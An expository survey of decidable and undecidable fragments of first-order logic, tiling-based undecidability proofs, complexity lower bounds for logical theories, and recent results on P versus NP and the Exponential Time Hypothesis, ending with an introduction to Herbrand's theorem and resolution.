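According to *The Decision Problem for Regular First-Order Theories* (2024), the standard classification sorts fragments of first-order logic by their quantifier pattern, the number of predicates and function symbols with one place, two places and so on, and whether the equality sign may occur. This gives infinitely many fragments, but Yuri Gurevich proved in 1969 that a finite list is enough to classify them all. Every fragment either contains an undecidable fragment on the list or lies within a decidable fragment on it. Many researchers contributed to finding the list,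 which has 16 undecidable fragments and a handful of decidable ones.

Results of this kind depend on whether we ask about validity or satisfiability, because negating a sentence turns every ∀ at the front into ∃ and every ∃ into ∀. A sentence with the pattern ∃\*∀\* is satisfiable exactly when its negation, which has the pattern ∀\*∃\*, is not valid. We follow the usual convention and call a fragment decidable if a program can determine which of its sentences are satisfiable. To check whether a formula is a theorem, we apply such a program to the formula's negation.

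### Why ∃\*∀\* sentences have small models

Take a sentence of the form

∃x₁ … ∃xₘ ∀y₁ … ∀yₙ ψ

where ψ has no quantifiers or function symbols but may contain equality and k constants. If the sentence has a model, it has one with at most m + k objects, or with one object if m and k are both 0.

To prove this, we start with any model, which may be infinite. It contains objects a₁, …, aₘ that make the rest of the sentence true when used as x₁, …, xₘ. We keep these objects and the ones the constants name, and discard everything else. If this leaves nothing, we keep any one object. The relations between the remaining objects stay the same.

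The sentence is still true in the smaller structure, with the same a₁, …, aₘ. For any y₁, …, yₙ chosen from the objects we kept, ψ was true in the original model, and its truth depends only on relations between those objects.

The proof fails if the sentence contains a function symbol f, because if we keep a, we must also keep f(a), f(f(a)) and so on. It also fails for the pattern ∀∃, because we may have discarded the only object that makes "there exists" true for one of the remaining objects.

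Bertrand Russell's barber, who shaves exactly the people who do not shave themselves, gives a sentence with one existential variable (↔ means "if and only if"):

∃x ∀y (S(x,y) ↔ ¬S(y,y))

Checking structures with one object is enough, and there are only two, since the object either shaves itself or doesn't. The sentence is false in both, so no population of any size contains such a barber.

The next example has three existential variables. It states that nothing bears R to itself, that R is transitive, and that R leads from x to y to z and back to x:

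∃x ∃y ∃z ∀u ∀v ∀w (¬R(u,u) ∧ ((R(u,v) ∧ R(v,w)) → R(u,w)) ∧ R(x,y) ∧ R(y,z) ∧ R(z,x))

A program has to check structures with up to three objects, of which there are 2 + 2⁴ + 2⁹ = 530. The sentence is false in all of them, because transitivity would make x bear R to itself. The sentence therefore has no infinite model either, and its negation is a theorem. If the language had another two-place predicate, there would be 2¹⁸ = 262,144 structures with exactly three objects.

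### Six decidable fragments

The best-known decidable fragments are in the table below. None of them allows function symbols.

| Fragment | Sentences allowed | Why it is decidable | What makes it undecidable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monadic | Only one-place predicates; equality allowed | k predicates distinguish at most 2ᵏ kinds of object, and q quantifiers cannot distinguish more than q objects of a kind | A two-place predicate |
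| Bernays–Schönfinkel | ∃\*∀\*; equality allowed | The objects chosen for ∃ and the constants form a model | A one-place function symbol |
| Ackermann | ∃\*∀∃\* | Each condition concerns one object and the objects it needs, so a finite supply of objects is enough | Another ∀ after the ∃ |
| Gödel | ∃\*∀∀∃\* without equality | A large enough random structure can supply what every pair needs | Equality, or a third ∀ |
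| Two-variable | Any pattern, but only the variables x and y; equality allowed | Sentences describe only pairs of objects, and finitely many kinds of pair are enough to build a model | A third variable |
| Guarded | Quantifiers only in forms such as ∀y (G(x,y) → …) and ∃y (G(x,y) ∧ …), where G contains all the free variables of the rest | Small pieces joined in a tree are enough to build a model | Requiring several relations to be transitive |

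In all six, every satisfiable sentence has a finite model. As shown earlier, adding a function symbol makes the Bernays–Schönfinkel fragment undecidable, because the negated formula for a two-counter machine contains only "for all" quantifiers, the constant 0, the function symbol S and two-place predicates, and it is satisfiable exactly when the machine runs forever.

For the Gödel fragment, Gurevich and Saharon Shelah found a proof in 1983 that uses probability. Consider the sentence that nothing bears R to itself and any two objects both bear R to some third object:

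∀x ∀y ∃z (¬R(x,x) ∧ R(x,z) ∧ R(y,z))

Suppose we take 50 objects and toss a coin for each ordered pair of different objects to decide whether R holds. For any two objects there are 48 candidates for z, and each is suitable with probability 1/4. The probability that all 48 fail is (3/4)⁴⁸, or about one in a million. There are 1,225 pairs, so the probability that some pair lacks a suitable z is less than 1 in 800. (The case where x and y are the same object adds almost nothing to this probability.) Most of these structures are therefore models. For other sentences, we choose at random only among the kinds of objects and relations that occur in some given model.

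This method relies on being able to add more candidates. With equality, a sentence can require that only one object has a certain property, so adding more may be impossible. Gödel wrote in 1933 that his own method would also work with equality, but Warren Goldfarb proved in 1984 that the pattern ∀∀∃ with equality is undecidable.

The two-variable fragment lets us reuse a variable by quantifying it again inside the scope of another quantifier. The sentence ∃x ∃y (R(x,y) ∧ ∃x (R(y,x) ∧ ∃y R(x,y))) describes a path of three steps using only x and y. But transitivity needs a third variable because it involves three objects at once.

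### Wang tiles and Berger's theorem

In 1961 the logician Hao Wang introduced a tiling problem to study the pattern ∀∃∀. A *Wang tile* is a square with a colour on each edge. The *tiling problem* is to determine whether a given finite set of Wang tiles can cover an infinite plane so that touching edges have the same colour. We may use any number of copies of each tile, but we may not turn them.

If the tiles cannot cover the plane, a program can find this out by trying all arrangements on larger and larger squares. This works because tiles that can cover every finite square can also cover the plane. Suppose we have a covering for each size of square. Since there are finitely many kinds of tile, infinitely many of these coverings have the same tile in the middle. Infinitely many of those agree on the middle nine tiles, and so on. The parts on which they agree grow to cover the whole plane.

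Wang conjectured that if a set of tiles can cover the plane, it can do so by repeating a rectangular block. A program could then search for such a block while searching for a square that the tiles cannot cover, and one of the searches would always succeed. But Wang's student Robert Berger refuted the conjecture with a set of 20,426 tiles that can cover the plane but never in a repeating pattern. Berger also proved that the tiling problem is undecidable.

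The proof translates each Turing machine into a set of tiles. Each row of tiles represents the machine's tape at one moment, and the row above represents it one step later. The colours carry each symbol upwards and carry the machine's state to the next square when the machine moves. No tile fits above a halting state, so a row that starts the machine can belong to a complete tiling only if the machine never halts. The difficulty is ensuring that the machine starts somewhere, since tiles for an empty tape could otherwise cover the plane on their own. Berger used non-repeating patterns to mark out larger and larger areas and made the machine start in each of them.

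### From tilings to ∀∃∀

We can now translate the tiling problem into logic. For tiles numbered 1 to k, we use two-place predicates T₁, …, Tₖ, where Tᵢ(x,y) means that tile i is at position (x,y). The sentence begins with ∀x ∃x′ ∀y and joins three conditions with "and":

- Exactly one of T₁(x,y), …, Tₖ(x,y) is true.
- If Tᵢ(x,y) is true, then Tⱼ(x′,y) is true for some tile j that fits to the right of tile i.
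- If Tᵢ(y,x) is true, then Tⱼ(y,x′) is true for some tile j that fits above tile i.

If the tiles can cover the plane, then the natural numbers are a model, with x′ interpreted as x + 1 and the predicates describing the part of the tiling where both coordinates are at least 0.

Conversely, suppose the sentence has a model. Pick any object a₀, and for each n let aₙ₊₁ be an object that can serve as x′ when x is aₙ. At position (m,n), place the one tile i for which Tᵢ(aₘ,aₙ) is true. The second condition makes this tile fit the one on its right, and the third makes it fit the one above. This covers a quarter of the plane, which contains squares of every size, so the tiles can cover the whole plane.

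The sentence is therefore satisfiable exactly when the tiles can cover the plane, so the fragment with the pattern ∀∃∀ is undecidable, even without equality. Andrew Kahr, Edward Moore and Wang had already proved this in 1962. They used a version of the tiling problem that allows only certain tiles on the diagonal, a condition that a sentence can express by restricting Tᵢ(x,x).

The objects a₀, a₁, a₂, … need not all be different. For example, if two tiles fit only in alternating columns, their sentence has a model with two objects, each serving as x′ for the other. Finite models correspond to repeating tilings in this way, so the sentence for Berger's 20,426 tiles has only infinite models.

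A small change gives a sentence whose prenex form has the pattern ∀∀∀∃, or three "for all" quantifiers followed by one "there exists". We add a predicate N(x,x′), require that every object bears N to something, and apply the three conditions to all x, x′ and y for which N(x,x′) is true.

These two results settle every quantifier pattern for sentences without equality or function symbols. A pattern with no ∃ between two ∀'s has the form ∃\*∀\*∃\*. If it also doesn't have three ∀'s before an ∃, then either no ∃ follows the ∀'s or there are at most two ∀'s. The Bernays–Schönfinkel, Ackermann and Gödel fragments cover all these cases.

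### Three variables and one relation

The sentence for a set of tiles uses only the variables x, x′ and y, so three-variable logic is undecidable too. That sentence needs a different predicate for each tile, but Nakamura (2026), in *The Undecidability of FO3 and the Calculus of Relations with Just One Binary Relation*, proves that three-variable logic remains undecidable with a single two-place predicate, even without equality. The paper is a corrected, longer version of a 2019 conference paper.

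One of Nakamura's translations shows how a single relation R can replace many. Every original object bears R to itself, and we add new objects that do not. If the original relation number i leads from v to w, we add a path of R-steps from v to w that passes through i new objects. A sentence can describe such a path with only three variables by reusing each variable once it is no longer needed. We cannot use fewer variables or relations with fewer places without losing undecidability, because the two-variable and monadic fragments are both decidable.

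### Maslov's class

In the 1960s the Soviet logician Sergei Maslov found a decidable class that covers several of the fragments in the table, provided they do not use equality. Fiuk (2026), in *Maslov's class K with Equivalence*, describes the version for satisfiability. A prenex sentence belongs to it if we can choose a block of "for all" quantifiers at the front so that each atomic formula, such as R(x,y), meets at least one of these conditions:

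- It contains at most one variable.
- Its variables are exactly those of the chosen block.
- Of its variables, the one with the last quantifier belongs to a "there exists".

Sentences with the pattern ∀x ∀y ∃z qualify because any atomic formula with more than one variable contains either z or exactly x and y. Fiuk's example is the rule that whenever a scientist submits an article to a journal, the journal has a reviewer who is qualified for the article and has no conflict with the scientist. Transitivity does not qualify because its atomic formulas use three different pairs of variables (x and y, y and z, x and z), and no single block can equal all three.

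In 2024, Fiuk, Emanuel Kieroński and Vincent Michielini proved that every satisfiable sentence in Maslov's class has a finite model, which had gone unproved for more than 50 years. Fiuk's new proof is much simpler. It adds predicates to rewrite the sentence in the form ∀\*∃ and then constructs a random model, as in the proof for the Gödel fragment. Fiuk also proves that the class remains decidable if we add a predicate that must be an *equivalence relation*, one that divides the objects into separate groups.

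Even a little equality can make the class undecidable. Fiuk adds the condition ∀x (Px → x = c), so that at most one object has the property P. We can now translate any sentence ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ ψ, where ψ contains no equality or constants, into

∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ ∃x₄ (Px₄ ∧ ψ⁺)

where ψ⁺ is ψ with x₄ as an extra argument in every predicate. Every atomic formula now contains x₄, whose quantifier is a "there exists" and comes last, so the sentence belongs to Maslov's class. But x₄ can only be c, so the extra argument makes no difference, and the new sentence is satisfiable together with the condition on P exactly when the old one is satisfiable. A decision procedure would therefore also decide the pattern ∀∃∀. The translation needs predicates with three places, and Fiuk shows that with only one-place and two-place predicates the extended class is still decidable.

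### Decidable fragments with infinite models

Some fragments are decidable even though some of their sentences have only infinite models. Elad and Shoham prove this for several fragments that are useful for checking software. Variables in these fragments have *sorts*, such as computers and messages. If the requirements of the form "for every … there is …" never lead from a sort back to itself, only finitely many objects have to exist, for much the same reason as in the Bernays–Schönfinkel fragment.

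Elad and Shoham allow one sort to lead back to itself, as in "every computer has a left child in the network". The objects of that sort must be ordered, and every sentence except the axioms for this order may use only one variable of that sort. Further restrictions apply to its predicates and functions. In one example, messages spread from the root of an infinite tree of computers, and we want to prove that whenever a computer receives a value, some computer above it has sent that value.

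To show that these fragments are decidable, Elad and Shoham sort the objects of any model into finitely many groups, according to which atomic formulas are true of them. They replace each group with a set of integers or strings that a formula defines, so that the new structure has a finite description. They use integers if the order is a single line and strings of letters if it is a tree, where one string comes before another if the second begins with the first. The theories of both structures are decidable, so a program can check any such description. It can then decide whether a formula is satisfiable by searching in parallel for a description and for a refutation. Five of the six decidable fragments they list are new.

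### Undecidable propositional logics

Truth tables decide ordinary propositional logic, but other propositional logics give "if … then" a different meaning, and some of them are undecidable. One is the *semilattice relevant logic* S, which Alasdair Urquhart introduced in the 1970s. Its formulas are true or false at points that represent pieces of information. Any two points x and y combine to give a point x ⊔ y, regardless of order or repetition. A formula φ → ψ is true at x if ψ is true at x ⊔ y for every point y at which φ is true. A formula is valid if it is always true at the point 0, which contains no information.

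In this logic P → (Q → Q) is not valid, because Q may be true at one point but not at the combination of that point with one where P is true. Urquhart proved in 1984 that several related logics are undecidable, but his method did not work for S. Experts, including Urquhart, came to expect S to be decidable. Knudstorp proved that S is undecidable, using the same formulas as for TWJ⁺. Each formula is a theorem exactly when a certain set of tiles cannot cover the plane.

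Suppose that the tiles can cover the plane. To find a countermodel, let the points be finite sets of natural numbers, and combine two sets by taking all their members together. We assign each set a position in the plane:

(number of even members, number of odd members)

The set {0, 2, 3} is at (2,1). Adding 4 moves it one place to the right, and adding 5 moves it one place up. The formula can therefore use "if … then" to require that a step to the right leads to a tile that fits. But adding 2 leaves the set unchanged, so the formula also uses four labels to record whether each coordinate is even or odd. If the label stays the same, there was no step, so the formula does not require a new tile.

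Conversely, we have to extract a tiling from any countermodel. The formula forces the model to contain a staircase of points, with alternating steps to the right and up. We can fill in the other points because we may combine points in any order. If p is a point on the staircase, x takes it to the right and y takes it up, then:

(p ⊔ x) ⊔ y = (p ⊔ y) ⊔ x

The point p ⊔ y is therefore the missing corner of a square, and repeating this step fills in the grid. In the weaker logic TWJ⁺, Knudstorp can construct only triangular areas, though they can be of any finite size. These are enough, because a large triangle contains a large square.

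Making an undecidable logic weaker or stronger can make it decidable. TWJ⁺ becomes decidable without its axiom that (φ → ψ) ∧ (ψ → χ) implies φ → χ. Adding φ → (ψ → φ) to one of the undecidable logics gives a decidable fragment of intuitionistic logic.

*The logic of bunched implications is undecidable* (Galatos, Jipsen and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar encoding for the *logic of bunched implications* (BI), which Peter O'Hearn and David Pym introduced in 1999. BI adds two connectives to intuitionistic logic. P ∗ Q means that we can divide the available resources into one part for which P is true and another for which Q is true. P −∗ Q means that if we add resources for which P is true, Q becomes true. BI is the basis of *separation logic*, which programmers use to reason about programs that share computer memory. Meta's program Infer uses separation logic to find bugs in millions of lines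 of code.

Each of the two systems that make up BI is decidable on its own, and three published papers claimed that BI is too. Galatos and colleagues identify the error in each. One paper uses a proof method that cannot prove the BI theorem (P ∧ (Q ∨ R)) → ((P ∧ Q) ∨ (P ∧ R)). The other two, one of them by Galatos and Jipsen, try to limit how complicated the steps of a backward search for a proof can become. But BI allows a proof to use some assumptions more than once, so a single −∗ in the original formula can repeatedly produce new combinations. Galatos and colleagues give a search that keeps returning to the same goal with one more assumption each time.

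Their proof uses only ∧, ∨, ¬ and −∗, and it assumes very little about negation. A related logic without negation is decidable, but it becomes undecidable if we add any operation ¬ for which P ∧ ¬P is always false.

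## How long decisions and proofs can take

A decision procedure must always halt, but there is no limit on how long it may take. Truth tables decide propositional logic, yet the table for a formula with 300 basic statements has 2³⁰⁰ rows, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 10⁸⁰). For a formula of this size, the procedure is no more useful in practice than one that never halts. Researchers therefore study how the running time grows with the length of the formula, usually in the worst case.

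### Propositional logic and NP

A program runs in *polynomial time* if its running time is at most a constant times a fixed power of the input's length n, such as n³. *P* is the class of yes-or-no problems that some program decides in polynomial time. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every yes answer has evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. Satisfiability of propositional formulas is in NP, because a row of the truth table in which the formula is true is such evidence. Validity is in *coNP*, the class of problems in which every no answer has such evidence, because a row in which the formula is false shows that it is not valid.

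Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that satisfiability is *NP-complete*, meaning it is in NP and every problem in NP has a polynomial-time reduction to it. His proof resembles the translation of machines into first-order sentences, and uses basic statements to record the checking program's memory at each step. Since a formula is valid exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable, validity is coNP-complete (Jutla and Sharma, *Why Pure Reasoning is Not Enough*, 2026). Validity is therefore in P exactly when P = NP.

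Adding quantifiers over truth values seems to make the problem harder. One of Jutla and Sharma's examples is:

∀x ∃y ∀z ∃w ((x ∧ y) ∨ (¬x ∧ z) ∨ (¬z ∧ w))

We can read this as a game in which one player chooses x and z to make the formula false and the other chooses y and w to make it true. The second player can always win by making both y and w true. Deciding such sentences is as hard as any problem that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, though nobody has proved that deciding them takes more than polynomial time.

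### How short formulas describe long computations

For several theories with quantifiers, logicians have proved that every decision procedure is slow. The proofs use short formulas that describe very long computations. As an example in the real numbers, let φ₀(x,y) be the formula y = x² − 2. To express that y results from applying this operation to x twice, we can write ∃z (φ₀(x,z) ∧ φ₀(z,y)). Repeating this doubles the number of operations each time, but it also doubles the length of the formula. A different formula avoids the second copy:

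φₖ₊₁(x,y): ∃z ∀a ∀b (((a = x ∧ b = z) ∨ (a = z ∧ b = y)) → φₖ(a,b))

Each step now adds only a fixed number of symbols, so the length of φₖ grows in proportion to k, while φₖ describes 2ᵏ operations.

This also shows that quantifier elimination for the real numbers can be doubly exponential. The formula φₖ(x,0) is true of exactly 2^(2ᵏ) real numbers. For k = 1, they are the four solutions of (x² − 2)² − 2 = 0. In an equivalent formula without quantifiers, each of these numbers must be a root of a polynomial in that formula, because the formula's truth value can change only at roots. A polynomial has no more roots than its degree, and if we write it with only addition and multiplication, its degree is no greater than the number of symbols in it. The new formula therefore has at least 2^(2ᵏ) symbols, which is more than 10³⁰⁸ for k = 10. James Davenport and Joos Heintz published an argument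 of this kind in 1988.

A program might still decide a sentence without writing out such a formula. The best general procedures for deciding sentences about the real numbers take doubly exponential time in the worst case, but the proven lower bound is only singly exponential.

### The cost of Presburger arithmetic

Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that every decision procedure for Presburger arithmetic takes at least doubly exponential time. More exactly, there is a constant c > 0 such that, for any such procedure and every sufficiently large n, the procedure needs more than 2^(2ᶜⁿ) steps on some sentence of length n.

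Presburger arithmetic cannot define multiplication for all numbers, but a short formula can define it up to an enormous limit. Let Mₖ(x,y,z) mean that x is less than 2^(2ᵏ) and xy = z. For k = 0, x is 0 or 1, so M₀ is easy to write. For larger k, let N be 2^(2ᵏ). Every number below N² has the form x₁x₂ + x₃ + x₄, where all four numbers are below N. With N = 4, for example, 14 = 3 × 3 + 3 + 2. We also have:

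(x₁x₂ + x₃ + x₄)y = x₁(x₂y) + x₃y + x₄y

Every multiplication on the right has a first factor below N, so we can define Mₖ₊₁ using several copies of Mₖ. We then reduce these copies to one with the technique we used for φₖ.

Mₖ also lets us express the remainder when we divide any number by a number below N. Together, these remainders determine any number smaller than the least common multiple of the divisors. For N = 16, this multiple is 360,360, and for larger N it is more than 2ᴺ. We can therefore express that z is the product of two such large numbers by requiring z to have the right remainder for every divisor below N. A number of this size has about 2^(2ᵏ) binary digits, enough to record roughly 2^(2ᵏ⁻¹) steps of a computation.

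The lower bound then follows from the diagonal argument about halting, with a time limit added. If a procedure decided these sentences much faster than the computations they describe, a program could use it to check whether any given program halts on its own text within the limit, and then do the opposite. Given its own text, this program would halt within the limit exactly when it does not, so no such procedure exists.

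For Cooper's procedure, Derek Oppen proved in 1978 that the running time is at most triply exponential.

The weak monadic second-order theory of one successor takes even longer to decide. It covers the natural numbers with successor and quantifiers over finite sets, and Büchi and Elgot decided it with automata. Jutla and Sharma describe how the automaton can grow exponentially each time "there exists" and "for all" alternate, so k alternations can lead to a tower of k exponentials. In 1972 Albert Meyer proved that the running time of every decision procedure for this theory, not just the automaton method, exceeds every fixed tower of exponentials. A tower of four 2's is 65,536, and a tower of five has 19,729 digits.

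### A circuit too large for the universe

Lower bounds on running time for long sentences don't settle how hard sentences of a particular length are, because there are only finitely many sentences up to any given length and a program could look up the answers in a table. Larry Stockmeyer and Meyer found a lower bound that includes the size of any such table. It applies to *circuits*, fixed networks of gates that each combine two bits into one. They proved that any circuit that decides all sentences of up to 610 symbols in the weak monadic theory of one successor has at least 10¹²⁵ gates. The result dates from Stockmeyer's 1974 thesis, and the version with these figures appeared in 2002.

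The proof allows each gate to compute any function of its two inputs. Stockmeyer and Meyer noted that the circuit would not fit in the known universe even if each gate were the size of a proton. If protons have a radius of 10⁻¹³ centimetres, about 8 × 10¹²⁴ of them would completely fill a sphere with a radius of 46 billion light-years, roughly that of the observable universe, leaving no room for wires. A different notation for sentences would only shift the figure of 610 symbols.

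There are 2^(2ᵐ) functions that turn m bits into one, far more than the number of small circuits, so some function needs a very large circuit. A short formula of the theory can define one such function. For any input, a sentence of at most 610 symbols expresses that the function gives 1 for that input. A circuit that decided all these sentences would also compute the function, so it must be at least as large.

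### Why many real inputs are easier

All these bounds concern the hardest sentences of a given length, which often have many alternations of quantifiers. Formulas from practical problems usually have few or none. Satisfiability for Presburger formulas without quantifiers is only NP-complete. John Canny showed in 1988 that a polynomial amount of memory is enough to decide sentences about the real numbers whose only quantifiers are "there exists" quantifiers at the front.

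NP-complete problems can also be easy on the inputs people care about. Formulas that describe a computer chip, for example, consist of many similar parts with limited connections between them, and solvers exploit this structure. In the blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow points out that good satisfiability solvers could exist even if P ≠ NP. Conversely, even if P = NP, every polynomial-time algorithm for NP-complete problems might be too slow to use.

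### Theorems with very long proofs

In an undecidable theory with recognisable axioms, no computable function of a theorem's length limits the length of its shortest proof, because a search up to that limit would decide the theory. So for every computable function f, even a tower of n exponentials, infinitely many theorems have no proof of f(n) symbols or fewer, where n is the theorem's length. If there were only finitely many, we could raise f to cover them. In pure logic, the formula for a two-counter machine that halts has a proof that follows the machine step by step. A much shorter proof may exist, but no computable function of the formula's length limits the shortest proofs of all such formulas.

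In a decidable theory, we can compute a limit on the length of a theorem's shortest proof from the length of the theorem, though this limit may be very large. Fischer and Rabin proved that, for any reasonable set of axioms for Presburger arithmetic, some theorems of length n have no proof shorter than 2^(2^(cn)), for some constant c > 0.

### Axioms that shorten proofs

Stronger axioms can drastically shorten the proofs of theorems that were already provable. For any number N, we can construct a sentence G_N that Peano arithmetic proves equivalent to "no string of at most N symbols is a proof of G_N in Peano arithmetic". If there were such a proof, Peano arithmetic would also prove that it exists, and would therefore prove ¬G_N. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, no such proof exists and G_N is true. We can prove G_N in Peano arithmetic by checking every string of at most N symbols, but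 that proof has more than N symbols.

Let N be 10^(10¹⁰⁰), and add the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. The argument above then becomes a proof of G_N that would fit in a book, because it contains only a short description of N. Without the new axiom, every proof of G_N has more symbols than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Gödel announced a general theorem of this kind in 1936. It concerns a hierarchy of systems of arithmetic, in which the first level quantifies only over numbers, the second also quantifies over sets of numbers, and so on. For each level and every computable function f, infinitely many sentences provable at that level have a proof of some number of lines l at the next level up, but no proof of f(l) lines or fewer at the original level. Gödel did not publish a proof. Samuel Buss published the first proof of the theorem for length measured in lines in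 1994.

In 1971, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski proved that if a theory T together with ¬α is undecidable, then no computable function limits how much adding α as an axiom shortens the proofs of theorems already provable in T.

To see why, suppose there were a computable function f such that any theorem of T with a proof of at most l symbols using α also has a proof of at most f(l) symbols without it. For any sentence β, there is a short proof of α ∨ β from α, and we can calculate its length l. We could then find out whether T proves α ∨ β by checking all strings of up to f(l) symbols. Since T proves α ∨ β exactly when β follows from T and ¬α, this check would be a decision procedure for T with ¬α, and by assumption none exists.

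If T is consistent and contains Robinson arithmetic, the condition holds for every α that T does not prove, because Robinson arithmetic is essentially undecidable. Even a false axiom shortens some proofs this much, although it may also prove false sentences.

### Gödel's letter to von Neumann

In March 1956 Gödel wrote to von Neumann about a version of the decision problem that limits proof length. Given a formula F of first-order logic and a number n, the problem is to determine whether F has a proof of at most n symbols. A program can decide this by checking every string of up to n symbols, but its running time grows exponentially with n. Gödel asked how quickly the running time of the best possible machine must grow.

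Gödel wrote to von Neumann that if the number of steps needed to decide whether a formula has a proof of length n grew only in proportion to n or n², machines could replace mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions, even though first-order logic is undecidable. Mathematicians would choose n so large that, if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking further about the problem. No reply from von Neumann is known.

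Gödel's problem is NP-complete if the input counts as at least n symbols long. It is in NP because a program can check a proof of n symbols in polynomial time. To show that it is as hard as satisfiability, we can translate any propositional formula into a first-order sentence. The formula P ∧ ¬Q, for instance, becomes:

(∃x Fx ∧ ∃x ¬Fx) → ∃p ∃q (Fp ∧ ¬Fq)

Each basic statement has its own variable, and the statement counts as true when the variable's object has the property F. If the propositional formula is satisfiable, the sentence has a short proof, which we build by choosing a suitable object for each variable. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the sentence is not valid and has no proof. We can calculate a polynomial bound on the length of the short proof, so an algorithm for Gödel's problem would also decide satisfiability.

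A polynomial-time algorithm for Gödel's problem therefore exists exactly when P = NP. An algorithm with a running time of n² would have the consequences Gödel described, but one that took n¹⁰⁰ would be useless in practice. Neither algorithm would solve the original decision problem, because no program can calculate, for every theorem, an n large enough to allow a proof.

### P versus NP in December 2026

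Whether P equals NP is still an open problem. On 3 December 2026, Fortnow called it the biggest in mathematics, now that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof. He believes that P ≠ NP and does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, "by man or machine". A proof would have to show that every possible efficient algorithm fails, and Fortnow thinks we understand computation too poorly for that. A reader replied that Kepler's conjecture also covers every possible arrangement of spheres, and that mathematicians proved it with methods that did not exist when Kepler stated it.

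Leslie Valiant's conjecture VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, was proved in November. It concerns circuits that add and multiply, and implies that no such circuits of polynomial size compute the *permanent* of a matrix, which has the same formula as the determinant but with every minus sign changed to plus. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs on the same day, and that researchers had regarded the conjecture as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. The proofs show that the circuits must grow faster than any polynomial, but they do not establish an exponential lower bound. Nobody has derived P ≠ NP from this result.

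### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH), a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP that has been neither proved nor refuted. It concerns *3-SAT*, the satisfiability problem for formulas such as (P ∨ Q ∨ ¬R) ∧ (¬P ∨ R ∨ S), in which "and" joins clauses of at most three basic statements or their negations. According to ETH, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps on some formulas with n basic statements.

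On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted ETH. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, the model's algorithm solves 3-SAT, and even counts the satisfying rows of the truth table, in a time that is polynomial in the formula's length apart from the factor

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

Here O stands for an unspecified constant factor. Dividing the exponent by n leaves log log n / √(log n) times a constant, which eventually becomes smaller than any c, so ETH is false. The fraction shrinks very slowly. With base-2 logarithms and no constant, it is still about 0.66 when n is 2¹⁰⁰.

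OpenAI's Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker running time that still refutes ETH. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, checked that the Lean statement expresses the intended result. An Anthropic model had independently found an algorithm on 16 October, without human input, and Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that this result also has a Lean proof. John D. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, describes an 18-page proof that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted in November.

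The new algorithms will not make any solver faster. Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries all possibilities on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ basic statements and clauses. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that, even with the best choice of details, no algorithm of Anthropic's kind improves on older ones for general 3-SAT formulas with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ basic statements, a number with 1,807 digits.

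The refutation doesn't show that P = NP either. For polynomial time, the exponent would have to shrink from nearly n to a multiple of log n. The refutation also doesn't give faster algorithms for many other NP problems, such as finding the shortest route through n cities. Reducing that problem to 3-SAT introduces so many basic statements that the gain in speed disappears.

Its main effect is on theory, because researchers had used ETH to prove that many other problems have no fast algorithms. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that most of these results still hold in a slightly weaker form under the *Satisfiability Hypothesis*, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. This hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(nᶜ) for any fixed c below 1, such as 0.99. The new algorithms are consistent with it because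 their exponent eventually exceeds nᶜ for every such c.

For propositional logic, the improvement depends on how we measure a formula's size. We can convert any formula into a 3-SAT formula of roughly proportional length by introducing a new basic statement for each of its parts. The new algorithms can therefore decide validity in a time whose exponent grows more slowly than the formula's length. But a formula may be far longer than its number of basic statements, n, and then a truth table with 2ⁿ rows may be quicker. Brunner and colleagues note that, for formulas with clauses of unlimited length, it remains open whether any algorithm can reduce the factor 2ⁿ to 2ᶜⁿ for some constant c below 1, even 0.99.

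## How automated provers work without a decision procedure

A program that checks every string in order of length will eventually find a proof of any theorem of first-order logic, but it is far too slow to be useful. Practical provers use faster searches, which sometimes also show that a formula is not a theorem.

### From Herbrand's theorem to resolution

To prove a formula, most provers try to refute its negation. Take the valid sentence that if there is something to which everything bears R, then everything bears R to something:

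∃y ∀x R(x,y) → ∀x ∃y R(x,y)

Its negation is ∃y ∀x R(x,y) ∧ ∃x ∀y ¬R(x,y). A prover first removes the "there exists" quantifiers by naming the objects whose existence they assert. If we write a for the first object and b for the second, we get two *clauses*:

R(x,a)  ¬R(b,y)

A clause is a series of *literals* (atomic formulas and negated atomic formulas) joined by "or", and it holds for all values of its variables. If an object depends on another, its name must contain a function symbol. The converse sentence, which is not valid, has the negation ∀x ∃y R(x,y) ∧ ∀y ∃x ¬R(x,y), and its clauses are:

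R(x,f(x))  ¬R(g(y),y)

This step, which logicians call *Skolemization*, may change a formula's meaning, but the clauses have a model exactly when the original formula has one.

In his 1930 thesis, Herbrand showed how to test clauses with propositional logic. An *instance* of a clause replaces its variables with terms built from the constants and function symbols. By *Herbrand's theorem*, a set of clauses has no model exactly when some finite set of its instances is contradictory, with each atomic formula treated as a basic statement. One direction is immediate, because a model of the clauses satisfies all their instances. For the other, if every finite set of instances is satisfiable, then some assignment of truth values satisfies all the instances at once, by the same reasoning as for tilings of larger and larger squares. This assignment describes a model whose objects are the terms themselves.

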